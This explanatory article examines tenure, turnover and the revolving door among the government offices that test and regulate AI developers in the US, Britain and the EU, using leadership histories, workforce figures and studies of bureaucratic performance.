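# Staff tenure, turnover and the revolving door in government oversight of AI developers

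## Who oversees AI developers, and what is the revolving door?

Public offices oversee AI developers (also called AI labs), the companies that build advanced general-purpose AI models, by examining the companies, testing their models, setting conditions on them or enforcing rules against them. The revolving door is the movement of people, in either direction, between government and the companies it oversees or buys from. It is relevant to AI oversight because this oversight is young, employs few people and depends on skills that AI developers also want, usually at higher pay. A scientist who can judge whether a model would help somebody make a chemical weapon is useful both to a government and to the company that built the model, and may well work for both over a career.

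How much such moves matter depends partly on what an office can do to a company. Some offices can only ask to see a model, while others can keep it off the market.

### Testing by consent in Washington and London

In the United States the main testing office is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation. It got its present name after President Trump directed agencies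 on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes that change.

CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of what models can do in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also assesses foreign models, is industry's main point of contact in government, and represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Because part of its job is to help companies, it is harder to tell when the office has grown too friendly to them. It has no power to demand a model, delay a release or impose a fine. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), contrasted CAISSI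 with the federal car-safety regulator, whose researchers crash-test cars, publish the results and set national standards.

The American testing arrangements began on 29 August 2024, when the institute announced separate memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would receive major new models from each company before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. In 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated the earlier ones to fit the new administration's priorities. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding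 Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that evaluators from other agencies may take part, and that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations.

President Trump kept participation voluntary in his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order provides for a framework in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence agency, decides which models the framework covers, based on a classified benchmark of cyber capability. Under Section 3(c), that part of the order gives agencies no authority to require licensing or pre-clearance. Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government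 access to frontier models* that a draft had set the review period at 90 days and that an early unsigned version would have made the vetting mandatory. Officials finished the framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary too. Crowell & Moring described it as a single page of commitments to safety policies, risk reviews, audits and third-party evaluations. In November the AP reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor these commitments.

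The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) works in much the same way. The British government opened it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in early 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models before and after release, and publishes research on their risks. Parliament has not given it the power to demand access, so it can test unreleased models only when developers agree.

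Relying on developers' consent can affect how testers behave even if none of them ever changes jobs. An office that embarrasses a developer may get that developer's next model late or not at all, so its staff have a reason to keep the companies willing to cooperate. Anyone who finds a testing office treating a lab leniently has to rule out this explanation before blaming the revolving door.

### Where the United States can compel

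Most of the binding powers that federal officials have used against AI developers come from laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, decides which sensitive technologies companies need a licence to send abroad or share with foreign nationals. It can refuse a licence and penalise companies that go ahead without one.

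In a private letter dated 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national, anywhere, used two of its AI models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched both off. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, called this the most significant US intervention in an AI company's operations up to that point, and noted that it raised legal questions about whether export controls can cover access to a model at all. The department eased the restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June, after Anthropic pledged to address security risks and to work with the government on protocols for future models. In the same weeks, OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable,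 Mythos AI models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government choosing his customers.

Since that June, the word "voluntary" has needed qualification. A developer can decline to have its model tested without breaking any federal licensing rule, but it knows that the Commerce Department has already stopped a product once with a letter.

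The Pentagon's AI office deals with developers mainly as a customer. It was called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office until November 2026 and is now the Super Intelligence Office. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* describes the office's support for the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform, two of the military's main data and AI programmes. The office can write conditions into its contracts, but they do not bind a company that declines to sell. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth can go further by designating a company a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. He moved to do this to Anthropic in March 2026, after contract talks failed. Anthropic sued, and the case was still open in early June, Tom's Hardware reported.

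White House offices exercise power through the agencies. The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on technology, and the National Cyber Director coordinates cybersecurity policy. Neither office licenses or fines developers. The June order gives both a consultative role, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that Lutnick had invited the heads of both to co-manage CAISSI. In October 2026 Trump added a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, which makes recommendations and has 120 days to report on the risks of AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force's charter includes the question of whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches.

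### The European Union's direct powers

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, so European officials do not have to rely on export or procurement law. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from a provider, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability on the European market, or order the provider to withdraw or recall it. The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

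These differences affect what an official could do for a company. A CAISI tester who wanted to please a company could soften a finding or delay it until after the release date. An official in the AI Office could help the company avoid a fine, and an American official with influence over export controls could help to open or close a market within days. Evidence about one kind of official therefore applies only partly to another.

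### Kinds of post, and how they end

Offices like these employ several kinds of staff. Some people have a set departure date when they join, and some already know who their next employer will be.

| Kind of post | Who holds it | How it normally ends |
|---|---|---|
| Political appointee | An official whom the current administration chooses, such as the Commerce Secretary | The appointee leaves with the administration or before it |
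| Career official | A civil servant who entered under merit rules | Resignation, retirement or a move to another office; a change of administration does not normally end it |
| Special government employee | A temporary US official whom an agency expects to serve no more than 130 days in a year, under lighter ethics rules | The days run out or the task is done; many keep an outside job throughout |
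| Fixed-term specialist | An engineer or scientist on a contract with an end date, often up to four years in US federal service | The contract expires unless the office renews it |
| Secondee | A person on loan from another employer, such as a university, another department or, under some schemes, a company | The secondee goes back to the home employer |
| Contractor | A worker whom a private firm employs and whose services it sells to the government | The contract ends or the firm moves the worker to another client |

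A secondee's future employer is known from the first day, while a career official's is usually unknown, perhaps even to the official. A ban on taking certain jobs after government would therefore affect the two quite differently, and it might not cover contractors at all, because they were never officials.

### Tenure, turnover and capture

Tenure is how long a person has served in a post or in an office, and the two can differ widely. A scientist who has worked at NIST for twelve years but took over a testing team last month has twelve years' tenure in the institute and one month's in the post. Turnover is the share of an office's staff who leave in a year. If five of twenty testers leave, turnover is 25 per cent. In an office that small, each resignation adds five points. The figure is the same whether the person who left was a new recruit or the only one who understood the biosecurity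 tests.

Cameron Stanley's career is an ordinary example of the revolving door. ExecutiveGov reported that he became head of the Pentagon's AI office in January 2026, having earlier worked at Amazon Web Services and led Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. He knows both a large supplier and the office that buys from it, which is a reason to hire him but also why people worry about such moves. His job history is not evidence of misconduct.

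Regulatory capture is the stronger claim that oversight has come to serve the overseen industry at the public's expense. Its economic theory dates back to George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that the state can grant companies things they cannot get for themselves, including subsidies, control over prices and, above all, barriers that keep rivals out. An industry gains a great deal from such favours, so it will spend money and effort to win them. The cost falls on millions of consumers, each of whom loses too little to organise against it. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit.

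Under this theory, strict rules can be a sign of capture as easily as weak ones can. In June 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory pre-release testing of the most powerful models by CAISI, which went further than the administration was willing to go. The Decoder, in *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, judged that the proposal probably reflected both real concern about safety and business interest, since compulsory reviews favour large companies that can afford them. The proposal alone does not show which weighed more.

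The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore oil drilling until the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, fits the definition more closely. It had let BP and dozens of other companies drill in the Gulf of Mexico without first getting the endangered-species permits that the law required. Current and former agency scientists said that when they found a high risk of an accident, managers overruled or altered their reports.

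Cultural capture works through shared outlook, status or social ties, without a bargain or payment. Charalambe Boutris, an inspector at the Federal Aviation Administration, said that he had tried to ground Southwest Airlines aircraft after finding cracks in the fuselage, but that supervisors who were friendly with the airline had stopped him. If friendship was their only reason, this was a simple case of cultural capture. Often it is subtler, and an official just finds the company's account of a risk more natural than its critics'.

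### Four effects that are easy to confuse

Suppose a tester leaves a government office after three years and joins an AI lab whose models she used to examine. People who object to the move may be worried about different harms.

The most obvious effect of her leaving is that the office loses her experience. She knew which tests had misled the office before and which company answers needed follow-up, and her successor will spend months learning this. The office would have lost just as much if she had left to teach in a school. A cooling-off period, which is a fixed time after leaving office during which the rules bar certain contacts or jobs, does not restore that experience and may deter the next recruit.

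If an examiner who left for an AI lab favoured her future employer, she did so while still in government. She may have written a gentler report because she hoped for the job. Colleagues who hoped for such a job but never got one may have done the same, and a count of those who left would miss them. Hoping for a job can also make an examiner more demanding, since rigorous work shows the lab how much she knows.

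People who join government from an AI lab may still feel loyal to their past employer. An engineer, for example, may have to judge the work of friends, or may still own shares in the company. Recusal, which means stepping aside from a decision because of a personal or financial interest in it, works fairly well for share ownership but less well for friendship. In an office where only three people understand the subject, it may also leave nobody to decide.

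Officials and developers can come to share an outlook without anyone changing jobs. They may have studied in the same departments, read the same papers and met at the same conferences, and come to agree about which risks are serious and which are fanciful. They may be right, but their shared outlook will not show up in records of job moves and will persist even if rules restrict those moves.

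## How long do overseers of AI stay, and why do they leave?

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American testing centre, stayed for a year. Of the two people the Commerce Department picked to run the centre in 2026, one lasted four days and the other about three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, now also runs the centre. Most figures on ordinary staff cover NIST as a whole, so the clearest evidence about the centre itself is the history of its top post.

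### The directors of the American centre

On 7 February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that Elizabeth Kelly, then special assistant to the president for economic policy, would be the first director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024; NIST, 2024). Kelly oversaw the first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. She left on 5 February 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025), sixteen days after President Trump took office.

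The record of the next fourteen months is patchy. In a June 2025 presentation to its outside advisory committee, NIST (2025) listed eight people in leadership posts, seven of them acting. It also announced plans to turn the institute into CAISI but named no head for it. The slides for a 27 March 2026 update on NIST's AI work (NIST, 2026) list the chief of staff, Andrew Kane, as introducing the centre. Neither document proves that the director's post was empty. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that three testing chiefs had left in about a year by July 2026, but named only two. Kelly would make a third, although she had left seventeen months earlier.

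In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Straight Arrow News, the administration pushed him out after four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House had found out about his time at Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported instead that Burns was still onboarding when the department decided to replace him with Chris Fall. If so, Burns may never have formally started. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a research nonprofit. Fall resigned in July.

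| Head | Status | Start | End | Time in post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | 7 February 2024 (announced) | 5 February 2025 | About 12 months |
| Nobody named in NIST's two presentations | Unclear | February 2025 | April 2026 | About 14 months |
| Collin Burns | Director, or chosen but not yet installed | April 2026 | April 2026 | Four days, or none |
| Chris Fall | Director | April 2026 | July 2026 | About 3 months |
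| Arvind Raman | Acting director, and director of NIST | July 2026 | Still serving on 8 November 2026 | More than 3 months so far |

When Fall left, the Commerce Department told Axios that it expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks". More than three months later, on 8 November, the centre still had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

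A Commerce official also said that the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* of July 2026. The evidence for this is thin. The department's April statement, as MeriTalk quoted it, praised Fall's scientific leadership and mentioned no time limit. The official added that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks, which would fit a planned handover. But Raman had joined NIST only on 30 June, so the search was less than a month old, and nobody was ready to take over. Quartz reported that the department gave no reason for the resignation. Fall may have agreed to a short stay, or the department may have called the appointment temporary afterwards to make an unplanned departure look orderly.

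Other technology offices in Washington have gone without permanent heads for as long. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, has had no Senate-confirmed director since January 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *Palantir CISO Michael LoSapio Nominated to Lead CISA*. Trump's first nominee withdrew in April 2026 after waiting more than a year for confirmation, and two acting directors have run the agency in turn. CISA's director needs Senate approval, but the Commerce Secretary appoints the head of CAISI, so Senate delays cannot explain the vacancy there.

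### How to measure tenure

The three finished terms in the table average about five months. Whether Burns ever started is disputed, and leaving out that term raises the average by half, to seven and a half months, because the table covers so few people.

Both averages leave out Raman, whose term has not ended. Leaving out people who still serve usually makes tenure look too short, because the longest stays are the most likely to be unfinished. Suppose an office hires ten testers on the same day. Two years later, four have left, after four, eight, twelve and sixteen months, and six are still there. The average finished stay is ten months, but the median stay for all ten must be longer than two years, because six have already stayed that long.

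Because offices hire people at different times, statisticians use survival analysis, which counts each person for as long as they have served so far. Suppose ten people reach six months' service and two of them leave at that point, so 80 per cent stay. Three of the remaining eight joined too recently to have completed a year, so they drop out of the calculation without counting as departures. The other five reach a year and one of them leaves then, so again 80 per cent stay. Multiplying the two shares gives an estimate that 64 per cent of recruits stay beyond a year.

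Surveying only current staff produces the opposite error, because it overstates how long people typically stay. In an office with two posts, one person might hold the first for ten years while ten people hold the second for a year each. The two people in the office on any given day will serve five and a half years on average, but the average for all eleven people hired is under two years. An office can therefore truthfully describe its staff as experienced even though most of the people it hires leave quickly.

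For a single post such as the head of CAISSI, a more useful measure is the share of time that somebody has held it. Kelly, Burns and Fall held the post for a combined total of about 15 of the 33 months from 7 February 2024 to 8 November 2026. Leaving out Burns barely changes that figure, and calculating it does not require guessing how long Raman will stay.

Time in post is also a poor guide to how much staff knew when they arrived. In 2024 Raimondo added five people to the institute's senior team, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. All five were new to their posts, but Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, had spent more than a decade managing research programmes for the government, and Mark Latonero, who led international work, had advised NIST before. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety,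 had run a team at OpenAI and founded a research nonprofit. Rob Reich, a senior adviser, was on leave from Stanford University and had a job there to return to.

### Staff at the centre and the 2025 cuts at NIST

The Associated Press reported that CAISI has lost staff, but didn't say how many. The centre receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If each employee cost $250,000 a year with benefits and overheads, that would pay for forty people and leave nothing for computing.

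Some of CAISSI's most important staff may leave without being counted in its turnover. In October 2026 Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the heads of the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director. If they stay on the centre's payroll, its records will show no departures, but junior testers may still lose the managers who used to check their work.

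In February 2025, two weeks after Kelly left, reporters expected mass firings at NIST. President Trump had announced plans to dismiss 497 of its probationary employees, according to Lawfare. Probationary employees are recent recruits, typically in their first year, whom an agency can fire more easily than other staff. Fortune (2025) reported that NIST was expected to lose as many as 500 of its about 3,400 employees. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described the AI Safety Institute as "gutted".

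The firings that followed on 3 March were much smaller. Axios (2025) reported that the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees, including 42 in the offices that manage federal semiconductor subsidies but no technical staff. Nextgov/FCW's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same totals and quoted a dismissed worker who said that two-thirds of the semiconductor programme's staff had gone. The February reports correctly warned of firings but misidentified who would lose their jobs, so they are not evidence that the administration fired the government's AI testers.

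NIST lost far more people over the rest of the year, mostly in less visible ways. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) shows, using data from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, that more than 700 people left NIST in 2025. NIST's workforce shrank by 17 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for the federal civilian workforce as a whole. The 700 departures amount to a turnover of about 21 per cent, based on Fortune's figure of 3,400 staff.

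Only about 80 of the 700 people who left NIST took the administration's deferred resignation offer, which let them stop work and keep their salary for some months. Another 73 were dismissed in March, and NIST completed no formal layoffs. These two groups make up little more than a fifth of the losses. The other 550 or so must have resigned, retired, reached the end of a contract or left in some other way. NIST replaced few of them, because the administration froze federal hiring in January 2025 and has since extended the freeze indefinitely. New staff made up no more than 2 per cent of the workforce at the science agencies Zhang examined.

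These numbers cover all of NIST. CAISI is such a small part of it that its own turnover could have been zero or 50 per cent without visibly changing the total. The problem is worse at the Pentagon, which shed about 75,000 positions over the year. That figure is almost no help in estimating turnover in its AI office, where the known change is the departure of Cameron Stanley's predecessor as head, Douglas Matty. He stayed within the Pentagon, moving to the Golden Dome missile-defence programme, ExecutiveGov reported. The hiring freeze also covers the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, though national-security exemptions may protect some of its posts.

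### Britain, the European Union and fixed-term contracts

UK AISI must have about $80 million a year, since $10 million is one-eighth of its budget. That lets it hire more testers than CAISI can, and any one resignation does less harm to a larger team. The larger budget does not show that British testers stay longer.

The European Commission planned for about 140 staff when it launched the EU AI Office in 2024. It advertised for technology specialists to work there as contract agents, who are temporary EU staff and can generally work at the Commission for no more than six years.

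A limit like this creates turnover even in an office where nobody is unhappy. If everyone serves exactly six years and start dates are evenly spread, about 17 per cent of the staff leave every year. With the four-year limit common in US federal service, 25 per cent leave, which is higher than NIST's rate in the turmoil of 2025. New offices also tend to hire many people at once, so many contracts expire together. A specialist who joined the AI Office in its first months would reach the six-year limit in about 2030, along with many colleagues.

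Managers at least know these dates in advance. Unless hiring is frozen, they can have a successor start before a tester leaves, or offer a permanent post to someone whose knowledge the office cannot easily replace.

### Pay and the other reasons for leaving

In 2025 the General Schedule, the pay scale for most American white-collar civil servants, had a maximum of $195,200 a year. NIST has its own pay bands, with a similar maximum. At about the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI advertised many research and engineering jobs with base salaries above $300,000, not counting any shares in the company. UK AISI offered between £65,000 and £145,000 for technical posts, but about half of the top figure was a special allowance added to the civil-service salary. Without the allowance, its most senior testers would have earned about £70,000.

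A gap of this size must affect who applies and who stays. It also makes mistaken dismissals hard to reverse. Axios noted in March 2025 that technical staff the government had fired and then wanted back might prefer the private sector.

Pay is a poor explanation for the recent surge in departures, though. Zhang found that the number of federal employees in the physical sciences fell by 12 per cent between 2024 and 2025, after falling by only 8 per cent between 1998 and 2024. Private employers paid more than the government throughout those years, and AI labs do not hire many of the geologists and meteorologists in that total. The government's treatment of its staff, however, changed suddenly. Pay does not explain the centre's leadership changes in 2026 either. Burns came from a highly paid job at Anthropic, and Fall went on to a think tank, as CSIS (2026) announced in October.

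The firings hit the newest staff hardest, and these included many of the government's AI experts. The Biden administration had hired 250 AI specialists by October 2024 and planned to hire more than 500 between September 2024 and September 2025, according to Lawfare. Anyone who joined under that plan was probably still on probation when the firings began. The AI Safety Institute probably also had many staff on probation, since it got its first director only in February 2024. None of its technical staff appears to have lost a job on 3 March, but they had spent the preceding weeks expecting to, which tends to make people look for other work.

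Political pressure is harder to distinguish from ordinary turnover. Kelly had worked in the Biden White House, and a new administration usually wants its own people in such a post, so her departure needs no special explanation. Burns is the clearest case of a political decision. Two former officials who described the centre's new reporting lines to the Associated Press asked for anonymity to protect people still working there from repercussions. Their request suggests there is fear in the office, but it doesn't show how many people have left because of it.

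A tester may also leave because the work seems to achieve little. The centre has had three names in under three years. In May 2026 it took down the details of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without a public explanation, Quartz reported, and it has stopped publishing its research. Scientists who care about publication or influence would have good reason to leave, though nobody who left recently has publicly given this as the reason. The centre's future is also uncertain because Congress has not written it into law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to make it a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk. A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but would not by itself raise pay or protect a director.

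### Schedule Policy/Career

To dismiss a career official who has completed probation, an agency normally has to give notice and a reason, let the official reply, and in most cases defend its decision before an independent appeals board. Schedule Policy/Career is a category of federal posts without most of these protections. President Trump created it in October 2020 as Schedule F. Biden abolished it three months later, and Trump revived it in 2025 under the new name.

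Trump moved close to 8,000 federal workers into the category on 3 June 2026, according to *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers* (Bogardus, 2026). *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (Wagner, 2026) reports that agencies had one week to carry out the change. It describes the workers as at-will employees, meaning that their agency can dismiss them without proving misconduct or poor performance. They make up well under 1 per cent of the federal workforce, but the category is for officials whose work influences policy, so they matter more than their share suggests.

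The White House says the change will improve accountability (Hunt, 2026, *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms*). The argument for this is serious. Voters choose a president to carry out a programme, and officials who help make policy can obstruct it while being very hard to remove. Slow dismissal procedures also protect people who do their jobs badly. But in oversight, an official who reports an unwelcome risk can look much like one who is obstructing the programme. An evaluator who lost an at-will post after a critical finding would have few ways to show that the finding was the reason.

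The risk of reclassification probably differs between the offices that deal with AI developers. A Commerce official who drafts export-control rules plainly works on policy. A NIST chemist who designs a test for dangerous knowledge has a good case that she does not, though a manager who decides which models to test and what to tell the White House might well count as policy staff. Reclassification can remove protection from someone with twenty years' service, whereas the probationary firings reached only recent recruits. Such long-serving staff may also be closest to retirement, which makes it easier for them to leave.

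Courts can rule against changes like these, but the probationary firings show that rulings may be slow to help. Zhang reported that a court found the firings illegal but did not order reinstatement for many of the people affected. Some employees were dismissed and brought back several times, and others sat on leave for months. In August 2026, a year and a half after the firings began, the government was still asking an appeals court to overturn a finding that OPM had wrongfully fired 25,000 workers. The government argued that the workers were "simply out of luck", according to *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'* (Atkins, 2026). A tester with an offer from an AI lab is unlikely to wait that long for a ruling.

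## Does longer service make overseers better, or bring them too close to the company?

A tester who has spent five years in an oversight office usually knows things that an equally clever newcomer does not. She also knows the people at the companies better, and may have come to like them or to see risks the way they do. Other industries have faced this trade-off for much longer. The US nuclear safety regulator, for example, has changed its limit on how many years an inspector may spend at one power plant several times.

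### What builds up with service

Anyone with the right training can run a test on an AI model, but judging the result takes practice. A model may fail a question about making a pathogen because it lacks the knowledge, because a safeguard blocked the answer, or because the tester worded the question badly. Someone who has seen many such failures will tell the causes apart sooner.

Experienced staff also remember what companies have told them. For example, somebody in government has to check whether Anthropic keeps the pledges it made before the Commerce Department lifted its export restrictions in June 2026. The pledges will be on file, but the official who negotiated them may have had doubts that were never written down.

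A security clearance, which lets an official see classified information, can take months to get. Until new testers have one, they can't see the classified benchmark behind the government's voluntary testing framework or discuss it with colleagues who can.

Working contacts are especially useful to an office that needs a developer's consent to test its models. A tester who knows which engineer at a lab can supply a version of a model without its safeguards may get it in days, sooner than a newcomer who has to write to the lab's general address. But the same contacts might make an official too friendly with the company.

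Finally, an official needs enough standing to say no to a company or a superior. That standing comes partly from a record of being right and partly from job protection, which a new recruit on probation lacks. It also depends on support from managers, which the inspector who tried to ground Southwest aircraft said he did not have.

How long all this takes to learn will differ between offices. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US nuclear safety regulator, stations resident inspectors at power plants. In 1983 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that these inspectors typically needed one to two years to get to know a plant fully. The NRC's executive director for operations, Callan (1997), reports this finding in a history of the programme, *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*.

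### How turnover thins out experience

A simple calculation shows why learning time makes turnover expensive. It is an illustration and does not describe any real office.

Suppose that an office always has the same number of staff, that a share *q* of them leaves each year, and that the office replaces them at once with people who need *L* years to become proficient. A post then has a proficient holder only if nobody has left it in the past *L* years. The chance that nobody leaves it in one year is 1 − *q*, so the share of proficient staff settles at:

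(1 − *q*)^*L*

Suppose an office has 20 staff, and new staff take two years to become proficient. If 15 per cent of staff leave each year, about 14 are proficient at any time (0.85 × 0.85 × 20). If 35 per cent leave, about 8 are. The number still learning doubles from about 6 to 12, so the office goes from having more than two proficient people to train each learner to having fewer than one.

| Yearly turnover | Proficient staff out of 20 if learning takes 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
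|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 17 | 14 | 12 |
| 25% | 15 | 11 | 8 |
| 35% | 13 | 8 | 5 |

The formula assumes that everybody is equally likely to leave, which is rarely true. Suppose half of the 20 staff never leave and the other half turn over at 70 per cent a year. Overall turnover is still 35 per cent, but about 11 people are proficient. If instead all the departures come after people's first two years, only 6 are proficient. The second pattern is a risk for AI oversight because an AI lab has most reason to recruit a tester once she has become good at the job.

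The assumption that the office replaces people at once also fails during a hiring freeze. At 35 per cent turnover with no replacements, an office of 20 would have about 8 people left after two years. All 8 would be proficient, so for a while the office could do as much skilled work as the office that kept hiring. But it would have nobody in training, so each further departure would permanently reduce its skilled staff.

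The formula also treats knowledge as permanent. That is roughly right for nuclear inspection, because the average American nuclear plant is about 42 years old (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*). An inspector who learned the layout of a plant's pumps ten years ago still knows something useful. But an AI developer may replace its leading model within months, and a test that was difficult for the old model may be trivial for the new one. A recruit straight from an AI lab may therefore understand current models better than a colleague with five years in government.

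Some knowledge stays useful after the models have changed, such as how a company behaved when a test went badly for it, which of its assurances turned out to be wrong, and how to get a nervous manager to accept an unwelcome finding. Long service in AI oversight is probably worth more for this knowledge than for technical skill.

### Studies of tenure and performance

In *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, the political scientist David Lewis (2007) tested whether experienced managers get better results. He compared 614 US federal programmes using scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), a grading scheme of the George W. Bush administration. White House budget examiners and the agencies together answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each programme, which produced a score from 0 to 100. Half of the score was for the programme's results, and the other half was for its purpose and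 design, planning and management.

Lewis then looked up the 245 bureau chiefs in charge of these programmes. The career officials among them had been in post for 38 months on average, compared with 20 months for Senate-confirmed political appointees and 17 months for appointees in the Senior Executive Service, the layer of managers below. Programmes under career chiefs scored about 70 on average, against 64 and 59 for the two groups of appointees. Appointees ran larger and more expensive programmes, which may be harder to manage, but their programmes still scored 5 to 6 points lower when Lewis allowed for this and other differences.

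Two parts of a chief's background seemed to explain the gap. Chiefs who had worked in their bureau before leading it scored 4 to 5 points higher, and each extra ten months in post was associated with another 2 to 2.5 points. Advanced degrees, private-sector management and experience in other federal departments made no detectable difference to the total score. Experience in Congress or the White House helped with a programme's purpose and design but not with its results.

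Lewis estimated that further tenure stops helping after 85 to 115 months, or roughly seven to ten years. His published coefficients imply an earlier peak, between about three and seven years allowing for rounding. The heads of the American AI testing centre have left long before either peak.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the tenure figures. A badly designed programme might both score poorly and drive its chief away, in which case short tenure would not be the cause of the low score. Lewis tested for this and found no clear sign of it, but such a test can easily miss a real effect. The estimates for tenure and bureau experience also became smaller and less certain when he allowed for differences between departments. Only about 7 per cent of the programmes he studied were regulatory.

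PART also measured how well a programme met its goals, not whether it was independent of an industry. A bureau that had grown close to the companies it oversaw could still plan clearly, keep its finances in order and always meet its targets. Lewis's results therefore support the case for experience but provide almost no evidence about capture.

For bureau chiefs, Lewis found that job security had the largest effect. Programmes whose chief served a fixed term scored 11 to 12 points higher than others, about twice the gap between career officials and appointees. He took this as a sign that some insulation from presidential control may improve management. Only 7 per cent of his observations involved a fixed term, so a few unusually well-run bureaus could account for much of the difference. The head of CAISSI has no comparable security in practice, since the Commerce Department replaced Collin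 Burns within days of choosing him.

The kind of appointee a president chooses also matters. *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis, 2010) used PART scores for 1,016 programmes and found that appointees from the president's campaign or party did worse than both other appointees and career officials. An office should not expect the same performance from a campaign worker in need of a job as from an outsider with relevant experience, even though both are political appointees.

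Longer service does not help much unless officials also have a reason to become experts. Lewis cites a paper by Sean Gailmard and John Patty in support of the argument that limits on officials' discretion can weaken their incentive to acquire and use expertise. Learning to measure whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon may take a tester two years. If her managers can ignore the result or stop her publishing it, she may spend those years on something else.

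A study of Brazilian schools, *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022), offers better evidence that replacing staff does harm. It compared towns where a new party had narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where it had narrowly lost. Luck partly decides close elections, so the two groups of towns should otherwise be much alike. New parties brought in both new managers and new ordinary employees across many services. An earlier version of the research, *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, found that the share of new municipal employees was 11 percentage points higher after a change of party.

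Test scores in the schools that the town controlled were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. That would move a middle-ranked pupil down to about the 47th or 48th percentile, a small drop for one child but a significant one across a town's schools. Other schools in the same towns, which the mayor did not control, showed no such effect, so a general decline in the town can't explain it. Gallegos (2023) reproduced the main results in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, with only minor differences in the calculations.

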